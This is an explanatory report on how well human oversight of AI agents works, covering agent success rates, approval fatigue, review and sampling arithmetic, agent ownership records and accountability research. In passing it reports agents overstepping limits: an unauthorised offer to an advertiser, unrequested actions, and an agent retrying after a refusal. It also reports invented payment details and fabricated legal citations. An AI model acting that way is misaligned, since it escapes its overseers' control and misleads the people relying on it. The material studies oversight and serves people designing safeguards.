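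Only the blazer incident looks like a deterioration. An agent can invent a payment address, or set a price without checking the cost, on its first day. These were faults in how the shop worked, and Claudius would have repeated them if left alone for longer, but they would not necessarily have become worse.

In the second phase, Anthropic replaced the model with Claude Sonnet 4 and later Sonnet 4.5. It added customer and stock records, better search, and reminders. It also gave Claudius a tool for creating payment links, so that it could collect the money before placing an order. Because software generates the links, the model has no payment address to make up. Anthropic also added two more AI agents, Clothius, which handled merchandise, and Seymour Cash, a chief executive whose job was to set targets and approve strategy.

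The business became more profitable and expanded to New York and London. According to The Decoder, discounts fell by about 80% and giveaways by half, although the new chief executive, an agent called Seymour Cash, had a mixed effect overall. A published summary of Anthropic's *Project Vend: Phase two* attributes more of the improvement to procedures and price checks than to pressure from Seymour Cash. This makes sense, because if an agent doesn't know what a tungsten cube costs, a rule to look up the cost before quoting a price will help more than a second agent that demands higher profits.

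The model, the tools and the procedures all changed, so it is impossible to say how much each contributed. Sonnet 4.5 might have made money with the original tools. In this case, people improved the agent by redesigning its work (upkeep) rather than by approving each sale (oversight). The case doesn't show what would have happened if they had stopped. Claudius also received unusual attention in both phases, because it worked in an office full of people who study AI and some of its customers enjoyed trying to get things cheaply.

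### What agents now finish without help

Unattended agents perform much better in the newest evidence from real work than in studies of old models, which can make them look hopeless. Their performance is still far below what a company would accept from an unsupervised employee.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), published in November, estimates how often coding agents complete the tasks that its researchers give them. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports these figures for tasks completed without human intervention:

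| Task | Success rate | Earlier rate |
|---|---|---|
| Would take a person 2 to 4 hours | 46% in October | 23% in March |
| Would take a person 4 to 8 hours | 35% in October | 13% in March |
| Monitoring training runs for problems | 79%, August to October | Not reported |
| Writing code that runs models for users | 25%, August to October | Not reported |

The type of task affected success more than its length did. Agents succeeded about three times as often at monitoring as at writing the code that serves models, while doubling the length of a task lowered their success rate from 46% to 35%. If errors had been independent and equally likely in every hour, the rate would have fallen to about 21%. The drop was probably smaller because some long tasks are easy for an agent throughout and some short ones are hard from the start.

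Monitoring also suits an unattended agent because it can run all night, the checks are much alike, and a warning missed in one check need not affect the next.

The rise since March does not show that agents improve when people leave them alone. OpenAI's researchers were using newer models by October, and OpenAI cautions that they may also have changed which tasks they delegated. If researchers learned not to give agents hopeless tasks, the success rate would have risen even if the agents had not improved. OpenAI also makes the models. Its September report used an AI system to judge which tasks had succeeded and left out those with an uncertain outcome.

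The figures come from an organisation where researchers cannot watch every agent closely. The Rundown AI reports that agents ran for an average of 5.7 eight-hour workdays per researcher per day. A researcher who spent eight hours only checking that work could give each hour of it about ten minutes. Researchers interviewed for the report still criticised the agents' judgement and complained of "AI slop", so a completed task is not always good research.

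Other measures differ widely. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced the "time horizon", the length of task that a model can complete a given share of the time. Length here means the time a skilled person would need. The paper used 170 tasks related to software and research. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares such benchmarks with records of real work. Naam estimates that the best models in September should have completed tasks of almost 27 hours 80% of the time. That is 133 times OpenAI's own central estimate, which implies a horizon of about 12 minutes inside the company.

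The gap is real but probably smaller than that. Naam had no benchmark result for 27-hour tasks and estimated the figure from scores on a different index. Naam also discusses the objection that real requests may be vague or impossible. If a fifth of the tasks that researchers delegated could not be done by anyone, no agent would reach 80% at any length. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) also reports that these abilities are becoming harder to measure. Agents are still likely to do worse on a company's own messy work than on a benchmark with a clear right answer.

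### Longer tasks and less attention

The evidence shows that success falls as tasks get longer and that documents can get worse when models edit them repeatedly. Mittal's results also show individual steps becoming less reliable late in a run, but only for models few companies would now choose. Shipper described an agent getting worse over weeks because its owner had lost interest. This is plausible, but these studies did not test it.

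They could not have tested it, because they did not vary how much attention people paid:

| Evidence | What varied | What people did |
|---|---|---|
| Mittal | Number of steps | Left every run alone |
| Laban and colleagues | Number of edits, document size, irrelevant files | Left every run alone |
| Project Vend | Model, tools, procedures and management | Redesigned the shop between phases |
| OpenAI | Length and type of task, and the models in use | Stepped in when they chose to |

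Mittal and Laban and colleagues show what happens when nobody checks the work. They had no runs in which a person checked it, so their results can't show how much a person would have helped. A reviewer who read all 20 edits might have caught most of the large errors, or might have approved a ledger in which the entries looked right but the amounts were wrong.

OpenAI's records come closest to answering this question, because researchers stepped in on some tasks and left others alone. In its September report, more than half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours had involved at least one human intervention. Some of those tasks would have succeeded anyway, and a researcher may have stepped in only to change the goal, so the figure doesn't show how much human help raised the success rate.

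A comparison of success rates with and without intervention could mislead in the opposite direction. People tend to step in when a task is going badly, so the tasks they help with may fail more often than the ones they leave alone, even if the help is good. OpenAI could measure the effect of the help itself by choosing at random which tasks researchers may interrupt. It would have to accept some failures that a researcher could have prevented, but with 5.7 agent workdays per researcher, it must already be accepting some.

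## Does human oversight improve the results?

Several research teams have tried to measure what a person adds by giving the same tasks to agents, people and both together. Their results vary widely, partly because "oversight" covers several jobs.

### Four ways to check an agent

A company can have a person approve each action before the agent takes it, review the finished work, check a sample, or step in when an alert goes off. Tarnbrook could use any of these for its invoice agent.

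| Arrangement | At Tarnbrook | Errors it can catch | What it costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval before each action | A clerk approves every payment | Harmful actions that are recognisable from the request | The agent has to wait, and the clerk reads hundreds of harmless requests |
| Review of finished work | A clerk reads the week's approvals before Thursday's batch | Mistakes in the result, including ones no single step reveals | Hours of reading, and it comes too late for anything the agent has already sent or deleted |
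| Sampling | A reviewer checks one approval in ten | Faults that happen often enough to turn up in the sample | Little time, but most individual errors get through |
| Intervention on an alert | Software holds an invoice if the firm has already paid for that order | Errors that somebody thought to write an alert for | Building the alerts, dealing with false alarms, and taking over a case halfway through |

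Approving actions and reviewing results catch different errors. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Dhanorkar et al., 2026) points out that the effects of a coding agent's actions may never appear in the code it produces. An agent could install unsafe software while writing a flawless program, and a developer who read only the program would not notice. An agent can also take 20 steps that each look harmless and still produce a wrong report.

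Some mistakes are also impossible to undo by the time anyone reviews the work. *CoworkerBench* (Barres, Mekala and colleagues, 2026) describes a test in which an agent played a television programming director who had to make room for a network broadcast. The agent rebuilt the schedule and told everyone who needed to know, but it also offered an advertiser a new slot before the sales manager had agreed. The advertiser replied as if the slot was available, so a reviewer that evening could have found the mistake but would have been too late to stop the offer.

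Approval can prevent this kind of harm only if people understand what they are approving. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports about agents and files, and found that weaknesses in user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 reports, users had turned on automatic approval, and in 31 the approval prompt gave them too little information. For example, a request to run a file called "setup.py" looks routine, but approving it allows any code in the file to run. Some products instead ask users to approve a whole plan, which *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) describes as a way to reduce fatigue. The user then has to trust the agent to keep to the plan.

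### People, agents and both together

The best-known comparison is *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro et al., 2024), a meta-analysis of 106 experiments that each measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. On average, the combination did better than people alone but worse than whichever of the two was better alone.

Human review can make results worse because reviewers can overturn correct decisions as well as wrong ones. Suppose an agent decides 90 out of 100 invoices correctly, and a clerk overrules it ten times but is right only four times. The clerk has fixed four errors and introduced six, so the number of correct decisions falls from 90 to 88.

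*Confirmation bias* (2025) reports that the losses in the 2024 analysis came in decision-making, while human-AI combinations did well at creating content. The combinations also tended to beat both people alone and AI alone when the people alone were better than the AI. But the experiments predate current models, and *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) notes that most of them tested systems that sort things into categories.

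Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated the exercise for generative AI, with 1,955 comparisons from 420 papers. The pattern was much the same:

| | 2024 analysis | 2026 analysis |
|---|---|---|
| People with AI, compared with people alone | +0.64 | +0.53 |
| People with AI, compared with the better of the two alone | −0.23 | −0.35 |

The numbers are in standard deviations, a measure of how much results vary. A company that only compares its staff's results before and after they get an agent will probably see an improvement, even if the agent would have done better alone.

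The newer analysis also found that combinations did better when people and AI handled different parts of a task. This is a correlation, and the experiments differed in many other ways. The analysis gives less support to the earlier finding about people who start out better than the AI, because adding AI brought no comparable gain in those cases. Only 171 of the comparisons included AI working alone. AI agents searched for studies and extracted the data, with small checks by the researchers. Many of the experiments probably involved someone using a chatbot, which is different from supervising an agent that does the whole job.

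*CoworkerBench* is closer to that situation. Barres and colleagues built simulated companies in which language models play the coworkers, and graded each workday against a list of things to do or avoid. In the main human study, 21 professionals did the same eight tasks, half of them with an assistant running on GPT-6 Astra.

| Who did the work | Checks met | Workdays with every check met |
|---|---|---|
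| People alone | 39.6% | 6.2% |
| People with a GPT-6 Astra assistant | 59.6% | 24.4% |
| GPT-6 Astra alone | 70.0% | 8.6% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra alone | 79.1% | 54.0% |

People using the GPT-6 Astra assistant met fewer checks than the model did alone, but had almost three times as many faultless days. They may have prevented some of the mistakes that spoiled the model's otherwise good days. However, the model's score may be unusually low because Barres and colleagues selected tasks that at least one of four models, including GPT-6 Astra, had failed. On a wider set of 28 tasks, the model alone had more than twice as many faultless days as other participants had with the assistant, but those tasks relied heavily on files that the assistant couldn't open.

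The newer model did best on both measures, so a company would have gained more from upgrading the model than from adding people to the old one. However, the comparison put the people at a disadvantage, because they were new to each company and the clock ran eight times faster than real time. An accounts clerk who has dealt with the same suppliers for ten years would know things that these participants could not.

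People and agents were about equally good at keeping confidences and treating colleagues fairly. People passed 56% of those checks and the average agent passed 57%. On the technical checks, people passed 69% and the average agent 95%. A person therefore has more to offer on questions of discretion than on arithmetic, but is far from a reliable safeguard on either. People also overestimated their own scores by 27 points on average, and their estimates bore no relation to how well they had done.

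Some studies find that people improve on AI. In *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy* (2026), people working with GPT-4o did better than GPT-4o alone, while people working alone answered 55.5% of questions correctly. The people who gained most from AI got information from it, checked for errors and relied on it when that was warranted. *Randomized Controlled Trials for Conditional Access Optimization Agent* (2025) found that administrators who manage login rules were 48% more accurate with an agent's help, and 43% faster at the same accuracy. That trial compared administrators with and without the agent, so it doesn't show whether they improved on the agent's work.

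The time people spend on review also matters more as agents get faster. *How Do AI Agents Do Human Work?* (2025) found that agents took 88% less time than people on tasks that both completed. At that rate, an agent would finish an hour of human work in about seven minutes, and a 15-minute review would triple the total time.

### When an alert brings in a person

*Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) reports a large experiment with real customers. In August 2024, the Chinese retailer Alibaba randomly assigned 302 of 647 customer service workers to supervise an agent that handled standard enquiries. The agent passed a chat to the worker when software detected that the agent couldn't solve the problem or that the customer was getting annoyed. Workers could also take over at any time.

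On the enquiries that the agent was allowed to handle, chats were 17% shorter than when people did everything. Customers were about as likely to contact the company again about the same problem, but their ratings fell by 0.41 points out of five. The results depended on how the worker became involved:

| What happened | Share of chats | Length | Repeat contacts | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alert about a technical problem | 44% | +19% | No clear change | No clear change |
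| Alert about an unhappy customer | 9% | +41% | +6 points | −0.93 |
| Worker stepped in before an alert | 12% | +10% | −3 points (weak evidence) | −0.52 |
| Nobody stepped in | 35% | −65% | No clear change | −0.86 |

Workers rescued chats with technical failures, though this took some extra time. They did badly with unhappy customers, partly because the alert usually came late in the chat. Wang and colleagues found that workers replied to these customers more slowly, wrote fewer messages and offered fewer solutions than in other chats they took over. Workers may have felt it was too late to win these customers back.

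Alibaba randomised the workers but not the type of alert. For each row of the table, Wang and colleagues matched the agent's chats with similar ones that people had handled from the start. The matching can't fully account for how annoyed a customer was, so some of the difference probably comes from harder customers rather than late intervention.

Based on the shares and changes in the table, the 35% of chats in which nobody stepped in account for roughly two-thirds of the fall in ratings. These chats triggered no alert because they met the software's standards. Customers got their problems solved about as often as before, but they liked the experience less. Better human intervention in the chats that triggered an alert would not have helped these customers.

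Unexpectedly, supervising the agent also made workers slightly faster in the chats it didn't handle and slightly improved their ratings there. Workers switched away from those chats less often, which suggests that having less routine work let them concentrate.

### Why people approve things they should stop

Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough independent checking, can affect even the first decision of the day. Approval fatigue builds up as people answer one prompt after another and stop paying attention. Loss of skill develops more slowly, as people no longer do enough of the work to recognise a mistake. These problems need different remedies, since a break can relieve fatigue but can't restore lost skill.

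Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports the largest test of how carefully people approve an agent's actions. A research company hired 1,053 professional testers to work with a coding agent, and replaced one permission request in each session with a request to run a clearly dangerous command. 13.6% of the testers refused it. They caught about 17% of these commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

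The decline looks like fatigue, although testers who click through quickly may also reach 50 requests sooner. But fatigue can't be the main problem, because even early in a session the testers missed about 83% of the dangerous commands. They may have assumed the agent was right or not understood the command. They also had little to lose, because they were working in a test environment and not on their own projects.

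Anthropic was arguing for replacing these approvals with an automated check, which blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands (89%). The testers refused only six commands that the check allowed, so using both would have stopped 943. Anthropic doesn't report how many safe commands the check blocked in this experiment. A company would need that number to estimate how much delay the check causes.

In ordinary use, Anthropic's customers approve 97% of permission requests but reject 39% of plans. People probably read plans more carefully because they are easier to understand than commands. But a plan is also a natural place to ask for changes, so many rejections may not be responses to errors. A high approval rate is also ambiguous. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, warns that repeated approval may reflect habit, fatigue or pressure to keep moving rather than growing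 trust. Refusing a request doesn't always stop the agent either. After one interviewee turned down several requests, the agent tried another approach.

In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) tested 113 people with no software background. They supervised a simulated assistant through a day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for.

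| Arrangement | Unrequested actions blocked | Time spent |
|---|---|---|
| The person approves every action | 59.6% | 142 seconds |
| A model screens actions and refers some to the person | 53.9% | 120 seconds |
| The person sets rules in advance | 39.6% | 129 seconds |

People blocked far more here than in Anthropic's test, perhaps because there were only 18 prompts and each described the action in plain language. In the second arrangement, the model correctly referred all seven unrequested actions to the participants, but they approved 46% of them.

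The rules did worst mainly because people avoided making decisions in advance. They chose "ask me" for 81% of the rules, and when the assistant asked about an unrequested action, they approved it two-thirds of the time. Some of these approvals probably reflected what people wanted and were not failures of oversight. For example, almost everyone let the assistant call the airport to confirm a flight.

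People may also change how they supervise as they gain experience. In Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), new users of its coding agent approved everything automatically in about 20% of sessions, while users with around 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. But experienced users also interrupted the agent in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for newer users. Anthropic sees this as a move from approving every step to watching and stepping in when needed. The Decoder gave the difference less weight in *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*, writing that experienced users "don't intervene much more often".

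Both readings are possible, because the figures don't show whether users interrupted at the right moments. About a third of interruptions supplied missing technical information or a correction, but 17% happened because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. People who reach 750 sessions liked the product enough to keep using it, so they may have supervised differently from the start.

Another model can do some of the checking if it is told what to look for. Barres and colleagues asked five models whether agents had handled their workdays well, without giving the models the list of checks. Four of the five objected to fewer than 40% of the workdays that had failed. All five approved the workdays on which the agent had made the unauthorised offer to the advertiser. With the list, a model agreed with a human reviewer on 93% of checks, slightly more often than two human reviewers agreed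 with each other. Reviewers need written rules on matters such as who may offer a customer airtime, whereas almost any reviewer would recognise a destructive command as dangerous.

### Does overseeing agents make people worse at it?

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue in an August paper that extended use of agents weakens the people who supervise them. In their phrase, "oversight degrades the overseer". The argument has four steps:

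1. To oversee an agent well, people need to understand the task, follow what the agent is doing and be willing to question it.
2. They keep these abilities by doing the work themselves, which they do less once an agent does it for them.
3. As agents improve, the remaining failures become rarer and harder to spot, so people have to deal with the most difficult cases when they are least prepared.
4. If developers use people's approvals to train later models, tired reviewers could teach those models to produce work that is easy to approve and not necessarily correct.

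The third step comes from the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge, who called it an "irony of automation" in 1983. Mitchell and colleagues support the argument with research on older kinds of automation, developers' accounts of how dull the work has become, and early studies of coding agents. In one of these studies, experienced developers assumed that an agent would do what its plan said and that code was correct if it passed its tests. The paper also cites a study that found weaker connections between brain regions in people who used a language model to write essays.

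This evidence supports the claim about attention much better than the claim about lasting harm. Brain measurements of people writing essays with a chatbot don't show how many errors someone overseeing an agent would miss. Anthropic's testers got worse within a single session, but they might have recovered after a night's sleep. To show a loss of skill, researchers would have to follow the same reviewers for months and test them on work with known errors. Mitchell and colleagues don't describe such a study of people who oversee agents, and they call for more research. They rightly present the fourth step as a possible mechanism.

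The second step is still plausible, particularly for new staff. A clerk who joined Tarnbrook before it introduced the agent has matched thousands of invoices by hand, but one who joins next year may never do so and would then have to judge the agent's work without having learned the job.

Mitchell and colleagues consider the objection that people will adapt to agents as they adapted to search engines. They reply that people evaluate the results a search engine returns, but have to authorise an agent's actions while the work is still going on. They partly accept another objection, that better tools would solve the problem, but argue that a clearer explanation won't help someone too tired to read it.

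Their proposed remedies fall into six groups, which Tarnbrook could apply as follows:

| Remedy | Example at Tarnbrook |
|---|---|
| Deliberate friction | The clerk records a decision before seeing the agent's |
| Better choice of decisions | The clerk approves only consequential payments, and sees related ones together |
| Monitoring of oversight | The firm plants known errors and counts how many the clerk catches |
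| Training and practice | Clerks regularly process some invoices without the agent |
| Workload and scheduling | Clerks take breaks and rotate between jobs |
| Role design | The reviewer knows the work and gains nothing by approving quickly |

Most of these ideas come from research on other kinds of work, and nobody has shown how well the whole set works with agents. Some also have drawbacks. Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that monitoring reviewers is a form of workplace surveillance, and that managers could use the results against staff. Practising without the agent also takes some of the time the agent saved.

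Reid and colleagues describe a related problem, "oversight saturation", in which agents produce more work than their reviewers can examine. Adding agents makes it worse, and the problem can go on for a long time before a serious error gets through. They recommend setting a maximum load for each reviewer and tracking how long each approval takes, how often the reviewer overrules the agent and how many planted errors the reviewer finds. If the load gets too high, the company should slow the agents down, pause the less important ones or add reviewers. A company that bought agents for their speed may find this hard to accept, but if the load stays too high, reviewers will probably cope by reading less.

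### Four hundred invoices a day

Suppose Tarnbrook's agent makes 400 payment decisions a day and gets eight of them (2%) wrong. Checking all 400 at three minutes each would take 20 hours a day, the work of two and a half full-time clerks. If the clerks noticed 70% of the errors, they would find an average of 5.6 a day and miss 2.4.

Checking a random 10% would take two hours and find

400 × 10% × 2% × 70% = 0.56 errors a day

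This is the same number of errors per hour as checking everything. On 57% of days, the reviewer would find nothing at all:

(1 − 0.02 × 0.7)⁴⁰ ≈ 57%

A manager who saw a clean sample on one of those days might conclude that the agent had done well, when on average it would have made about eight mistakes. Over 20 working days, however, the samples should turn up about 11 errors. If the number rose to 22, Tarnbrook would have good reason to look for a new fault. Random sampling is useful for measuring an agent's error rate, but it protects very few individual payments.

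The clerk can do much more good in the same two hours by choosing which payments to check. Suppose 40 of the 400 payments average £6,000 and the other 360 average £100. Errors are equally common in both groups, and the firm loses the full amount of any wrong payment it doesn't catch.

| What the clerks check | Hours a day | Errors found | Loss prevented |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 payments chosen at random | 2 | 0.56 | £386 |
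| The 40 large payments | 2 | 0.56 | £3,360 |
| All 400 payments | 20 | 5.6 | £3,864 |

Checking the large payments finds no more errors than checking the random sample but prevents almost nine times as much loss. Extending the check to the small payments takes another 18 hours and saves £504, or £28 an hour, so it loses money if a clerk costs £30 an hour.

In general, a check is worth making when

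p × d × L > c

where p is the chance that the decision is wrong, d is the chance that the reviewer notices, L is the loss that the reviewer could still prevent, and c is the cost of the check. Three minutes of a clerk's time costs £1.50, so at Tarnbrook L has to be more than about £107.

L depends on the size of the payment and on whether the firm can get it back. If regular suppliers return nine duplicate payments in ten, the expected loss from the second £8,400 payment for the compressor is only £840. A £2,000 payment to a fraudster's bank account is probably gone for good, so a clerk should check that one first. *Let the Agent Do It?* recommends that permission requests show whether an action is reversible, which would help people set priorities. Anthropic estimated that only 0.8% of almost a million sampled actions by agents using its models appeared irreversible, so a person who approved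 only those would review very few actions.

The 70% detection rate is also unlikely to hold if Tarnbrook's clerks have to check everything. If boredom reduced the rate to 10%, they would find 0.8 errors in 20 hours and prevent £552 of losses, less than the £3,360 they would prevent in two careful hours on the large payments.

Whether reviewers catch an error also depends on its type. A clerk who didn't remember the first compressor invoice would have had to search earlier payments to find the duplicate. Software can do that search for all 400 invoices in seconds.

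### When a reviewer is worth having

A reviewer helps most when they have information the agent lacks and can still prevent the harm. For example, when a request arrives to change a supplier's bank details, a clerk can phone someone they have dealt with for years and ask whether it is genuine. The clerk adds much less by reading the same documents the agent has already compared.

Human review adds nothing but delay when mistakes are easy to reverse, or when an automated check already catches nearly everything the person would. If an agent puts an invoice in the wrong folder, moving it later takes less work than having someone approve every folder. A reviewer who is less accurate than the agent and has no information the agent lacks also adds delay, and can make the results worse.

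False assurance is more dangerous, because the company may take other risks while relying on a check that isn't really happening. Tarnbrook's finance manager releases 130 payments on a Thursday. Checking them at three minutes each would take six and a half hours, so the manager's approval is almost no evidence that any particular payment is correct. Planting a few known errors in the batch would show how well the check works. Making the manager personally answerable for mistakes might encourage more careful checking, but it would not give the manager more time to do it.

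The manager should keep the power to hold the batch. If software finds a duplicate on Wednesday, somebody has to be able to stop the payment before Thursday.

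## Does naming a responsible person reduce errors?

When the finance director asks why Tarnbrook paid for one compressor twice, the head of accounts payable has to answer. Companies name an owner partly so that somebody can explain such errors, and partly in the hope that a person who expects to explain them will take more care. A good list of names is enough for the first purpose, but the second depends on how people behave. The main experiment suggesting that people do take more care is a flight-simulator study from 2000.

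### Owning an agent and owning its output

The owner of an agent controls what it may do and which systems it can access, while the owner of an output is accountable for one particular document, payment or code change. At Tarnbrook, the head of accounts payable owns the invoice agent, and the finance manager owns each batch of payments after releasing it.

The two owners can prevent different errors. The head of accounts payable could have had the rule about invoice numbers changed, which would have stopped every duplicate of this kind, while the finance manager could have stopped only the ones in that Thursday's batch. But the finance manager might know that Tarnbrook is in dispute with a supplier and shouldn't pay it this week, something no one would think to write into the agent's instructions.

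With a personal agent, the same employee is usually responsible for its mistakes and able to correct it. Shipper, for example, felt responsible for R2-C2's public mistakes and could also correct the agent. With a shared agent, these roles fall to different people. At Sentry, the person whose name goes on one of Junior's code changes may have no say in how Junior works, and the engineers who maintain Junior may never see the request that led to the change.

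### An ownership record for the invoice agent

Tarnbrook could put both kinds of ownership in one short record. In practice each role would have a person's name beside it.

| Entry | Invoice agent |
|---|---|
| Purpose | Approves supplier invoices that match an order and a delivery record |
| Agent's owner | Head of accounts payable |
| Deputy | Senior accounts clerk, with the same powers when the owner is away |
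| Maintainer | A platform engineer, who changes the instructions and connections when the owner asks |
| Owner of each output | The clerk, for invoices the clerk decides; the agent's owner, for invoices the agent approves alone; the finance manager, for each batch released |
| Limits | Approves only invoices below £10,000. Cannot change bank details, add suppliers or release payments. The accounting system enforces these limits |
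| Power to stop it | Any accounts clerk can hold an invoice or pause the agent. Only the owner or deputy can restart it |
| Review date | 1 March 2027, then every three months, and whenever the model or a major supplier's invoice format changes |
| Transfer | The new owner accepts in writing before the old one leaves. If nobody has accepted by then, the agent stops approving invoices |

An entry that listed "Finance" as the owner would be much less useful, because no particular person would expect the phone call. The deputy matters because Tarnbrook pays suppliers every Thursday, and the head of accounts payable is on holiday for five or six Thursdays a year.

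A quarterly review alone might not have prevented the duplicate payment, because the supplier could have changed its billing software the day after a review. The record therefore also lists a change in invoice format as a reason for a review, although somebody still has to notice the change.

The transfer rule is deliberately inconvenient. Without the agent, clerks would have to check every invoice by hand, so managers would have a strong reason to find a new owner quickly.

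### How Microsoft attaches a person to an agent

Software can make parts of such a record compulsory. Microsoft's Entra controls who can sign in to a company's systems, and Entra Agent ID gives each agent its own identity, like an employee's account. Microsoft requires every agent identity to have at least one "sponsor", who decides whether the company still needs the agent and requests access on its behalf.

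Microsoft uses "owner" to mean a technical administrator, so the platform engineer would be the owner of Tarnbrook's invoice agent, and the head of accounts payable would be its sponsor.

| | Sponsor | Owner, in Microsoft's sense |
|---|---|---|
| Typical person | Team lead or product manager | Developer or IT administrator |
| Compulsory | Yes | No |
| Can disable the agent | Yes | Yes |
| Can re-enable it | No | Yes |
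| Can change its settings and credentials | No | Yes |
| Can change its sponsors | Yes | Yes |

Microsoft's documentation used to say that sponsors could re-enable agents as well as disable them. *Agent Owners Sponsors Managers* (2026) records the correction in September, which tells sponsors who disable an agent by mistake to contact an owner or administrator. This design is reasonable because stopping an agent should be easier than restarting it. But if an agent needs correcting rather than stopping, the sponsor can do little except ask someone else to correct it.

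Entra's sponsor requirement is easy to meet without making anyone feel responsible. If an employee creates an agent through an application and names no sponsor, Entra makes that employee the sponsor. A group can also be a sponsor, and every member then has a sponsor's powers. A department of 200 people could therefore meet the requirement even if each of them assumed somebody else was looking after the agent.

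Departures are a bigger weakness. When a sponsor leaves, Entra transfers the sponsor's agents to that person's manager. Microsoft's *Configure Lifecycle Workflows for Sponsor Mover/Leaver Scenarios* warns that the agent keeps its permissions but, unless the company has set up notifications, "no human actively knows they are now responsible". An automated workflow can email the manager and any co-sponsors. That helps, but a manager who inherits a dozen agents in one morning may give the email as little attention as people give permission prompts.

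Entra can therefore ensure that an agent has a named person to contact when something goes wrong, but not that this person has ever looked at the agent's work.

### Experiments on accountability

The most relevant experiments are studies of automation bias in aviation, done long before language models existed. In *Automation*, a report for NASA, Skitka describes a test in which 80 students flew eight simulated flights. They had to keep a target centred with a joystick while responding to events such as a gauge entering its red zone. Half had a computerised aid that announced the events and told them what to do.

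The aid missed six of the 100 events. Students who had it missed an average of 2.44 of those six, while students without it missed 0.18. On another six events, the aid gave a recommendation that contradicted the other instruments. Students followed this bad advice 3.92 times out of six on average, even though the researchers had told them the aid could be wrong and the other instruments were always accurate. They still responded correctly to more events overall than students without the aid (88.7 against 83.7), because the aid was usually right.

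In *Accountability and Automation Bias* (2000), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick then tested whether accountability would reduce both kinds of error. Participants made fewer of both when they had to answer for their overall performance or for the accuracy of their decisions. The researchers chose who would be accountable, so the result can't be explained by careful people volunteering for responsibility.

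Whether accountability reduces errors therefore seems to depend partly on what people are accountable for. If Tarnbrook judged its clerks by how many invoices they cleared in an hour, they would be accountable for their speed, but they would have a reason to check each invoice less carefully.

In an earlier flight simulation with professional pilots, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues also varied accountability, but found no significant effect on performance. Pilots who said they felt accountable double-checked the automation more and made fewer errors, but this is a correlation, and conscientious pilots may be more likely both to feel accountable and to double-check.

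The difference may be because pilots already answer for their passengers' lives, so an experimenter's instructions add little. Many people who oversee agents are more like the pilots than the students. An accountant who already expects to explain every wrong payment may not become more careful when a form names them as the owner.

Experiments from 2025 or 2026 that vary how accountable people are when they use AI are hard to find. The closest is *When Thinking Pays Off* (2025), which changed the incentives of people making decisions with AI advice. The new incentives significantly reduced their overreliance on the AI and improved the joint results. But rewarding people for good decisions is different from requiring them to explain bad ones, and a company that adds a responsible person's name to a record usually doesn't change people's pay or targets.

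Naming someone may also do little to reduce errors if nobody looks at them. Axios' *AI is still getting things wrong, more confidently than ever* (2026) describes a March paper on service workers who failed to check AI-generated content, mainly because no one was paying attention to the errors. At Tarnbrook, the monthly sample of payments might therefore do more than the ownership record to make the clerks careful, if somebody discusses the results with them.

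A fair experiment would also have to count good work that reviewers rejected. If a clerk has to explain a wrong payment but not a late one, the clerk's safest choice is to hold any payment that looks slightly unusual. Errors would fall, but suppliers would wait longer for their money.

### Code ownership and faults

Software companies have much more data on ownership than on accountability. *Don't Touch My Code!* (Bird, Nagappan and colleagues, 2011) compared ownership with failures in Windows Vista and Windows 7. Components had more pre-release faults and post-release failures when many developers with little experience of them had made changes, and fewer when one developer had made a larger share of the changes.

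"Ownership" here meant a share of the work, so a developer could count as a component's owner without being given responsibility for it. A major contributor had made at least 5% of the changes to a component and a minor contributor had made less, according to *Week 8 Status* (2015) by Software Archeology @ RIT, a university project that reused the definitions. A minor contributor to one component was often a major contributor to another that depended on it. Such a developer might make a small change to the first component to get their own working, without knowing what else the change would affect.

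The link is a correlation, and responsibility is only one possible explanation. Another is that major contributors know the code better. Faults may also increase the number of contributors, because a component that keeps breaking needs more people to repair it.

The link between code ownership and software quality also varies in strength between projects. *An Analysis of the Effect of Code Ownership on Software Quality* (Gall, Devanbu and colleagues, 2010) found a relationship in Windows Vista, the programming tool Eclipse and the Firefox browser, but it was not equally strong in all three. *Code Ownership and Software Quality*, a later study from Microsoft, notes that research on other open-source software had raised doubts about whether ownership affects quality in general. DX summarises evidence that individual files and folders with more contributors had more bugs, whereas measures of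 ownership by whole organisations were only weakly linked to bugs.

If knowledge explains most of the relationship, appointing an owner who has never read an agent's instructions will achieve little. Kate Lee's corrections improve Every's copy-editing agent, but naming her as the owner of an agent that approves invoices would not have the same effect.

### Invented citations in court

Lawyers were personally responsible for their court filings long before AI. They sign what they file, and courts can fine or suspend them. In 2023 a judge in Manhattan sanctioned two lawyers for a brief that cited cases ChatGPT had made up. If a signature and a well-publicised penalty were enough to prevent such errors, the problem should have largely ended after that case.

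The number of court cases involving fake citations and other AI-generated falsehoods has grown. Damien Charlotin, a researcher at the French business school HEC Paris, keeps a database of these decisions, which contained 2,334 cases on 23 November 2026 (Robert, 2026, *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*). Most involve people representing themselves, but more than 800 involve licensed lawyers (Hicks, 2026, *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records*). Vaquill (2026), which sells legal data, counted the American cases involving lawyers and found four in 2023, 14 in 2024, 207 in 2025 and 361 in 2026 up to 12 October.

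Lawyers sometimes repeat the error even after a direct warning. In April, the Alabama Supreme Court sanctioned a lawyer who had promised not to cite invented cases again and then, Scientific American reports, did so in "the very next sentence". Pfefferkorn observes in *Who's Submitting AI-Tainted Filings in Court?* that the problem has persisted despite court orders on AI, formal ethics opinions and training courses.

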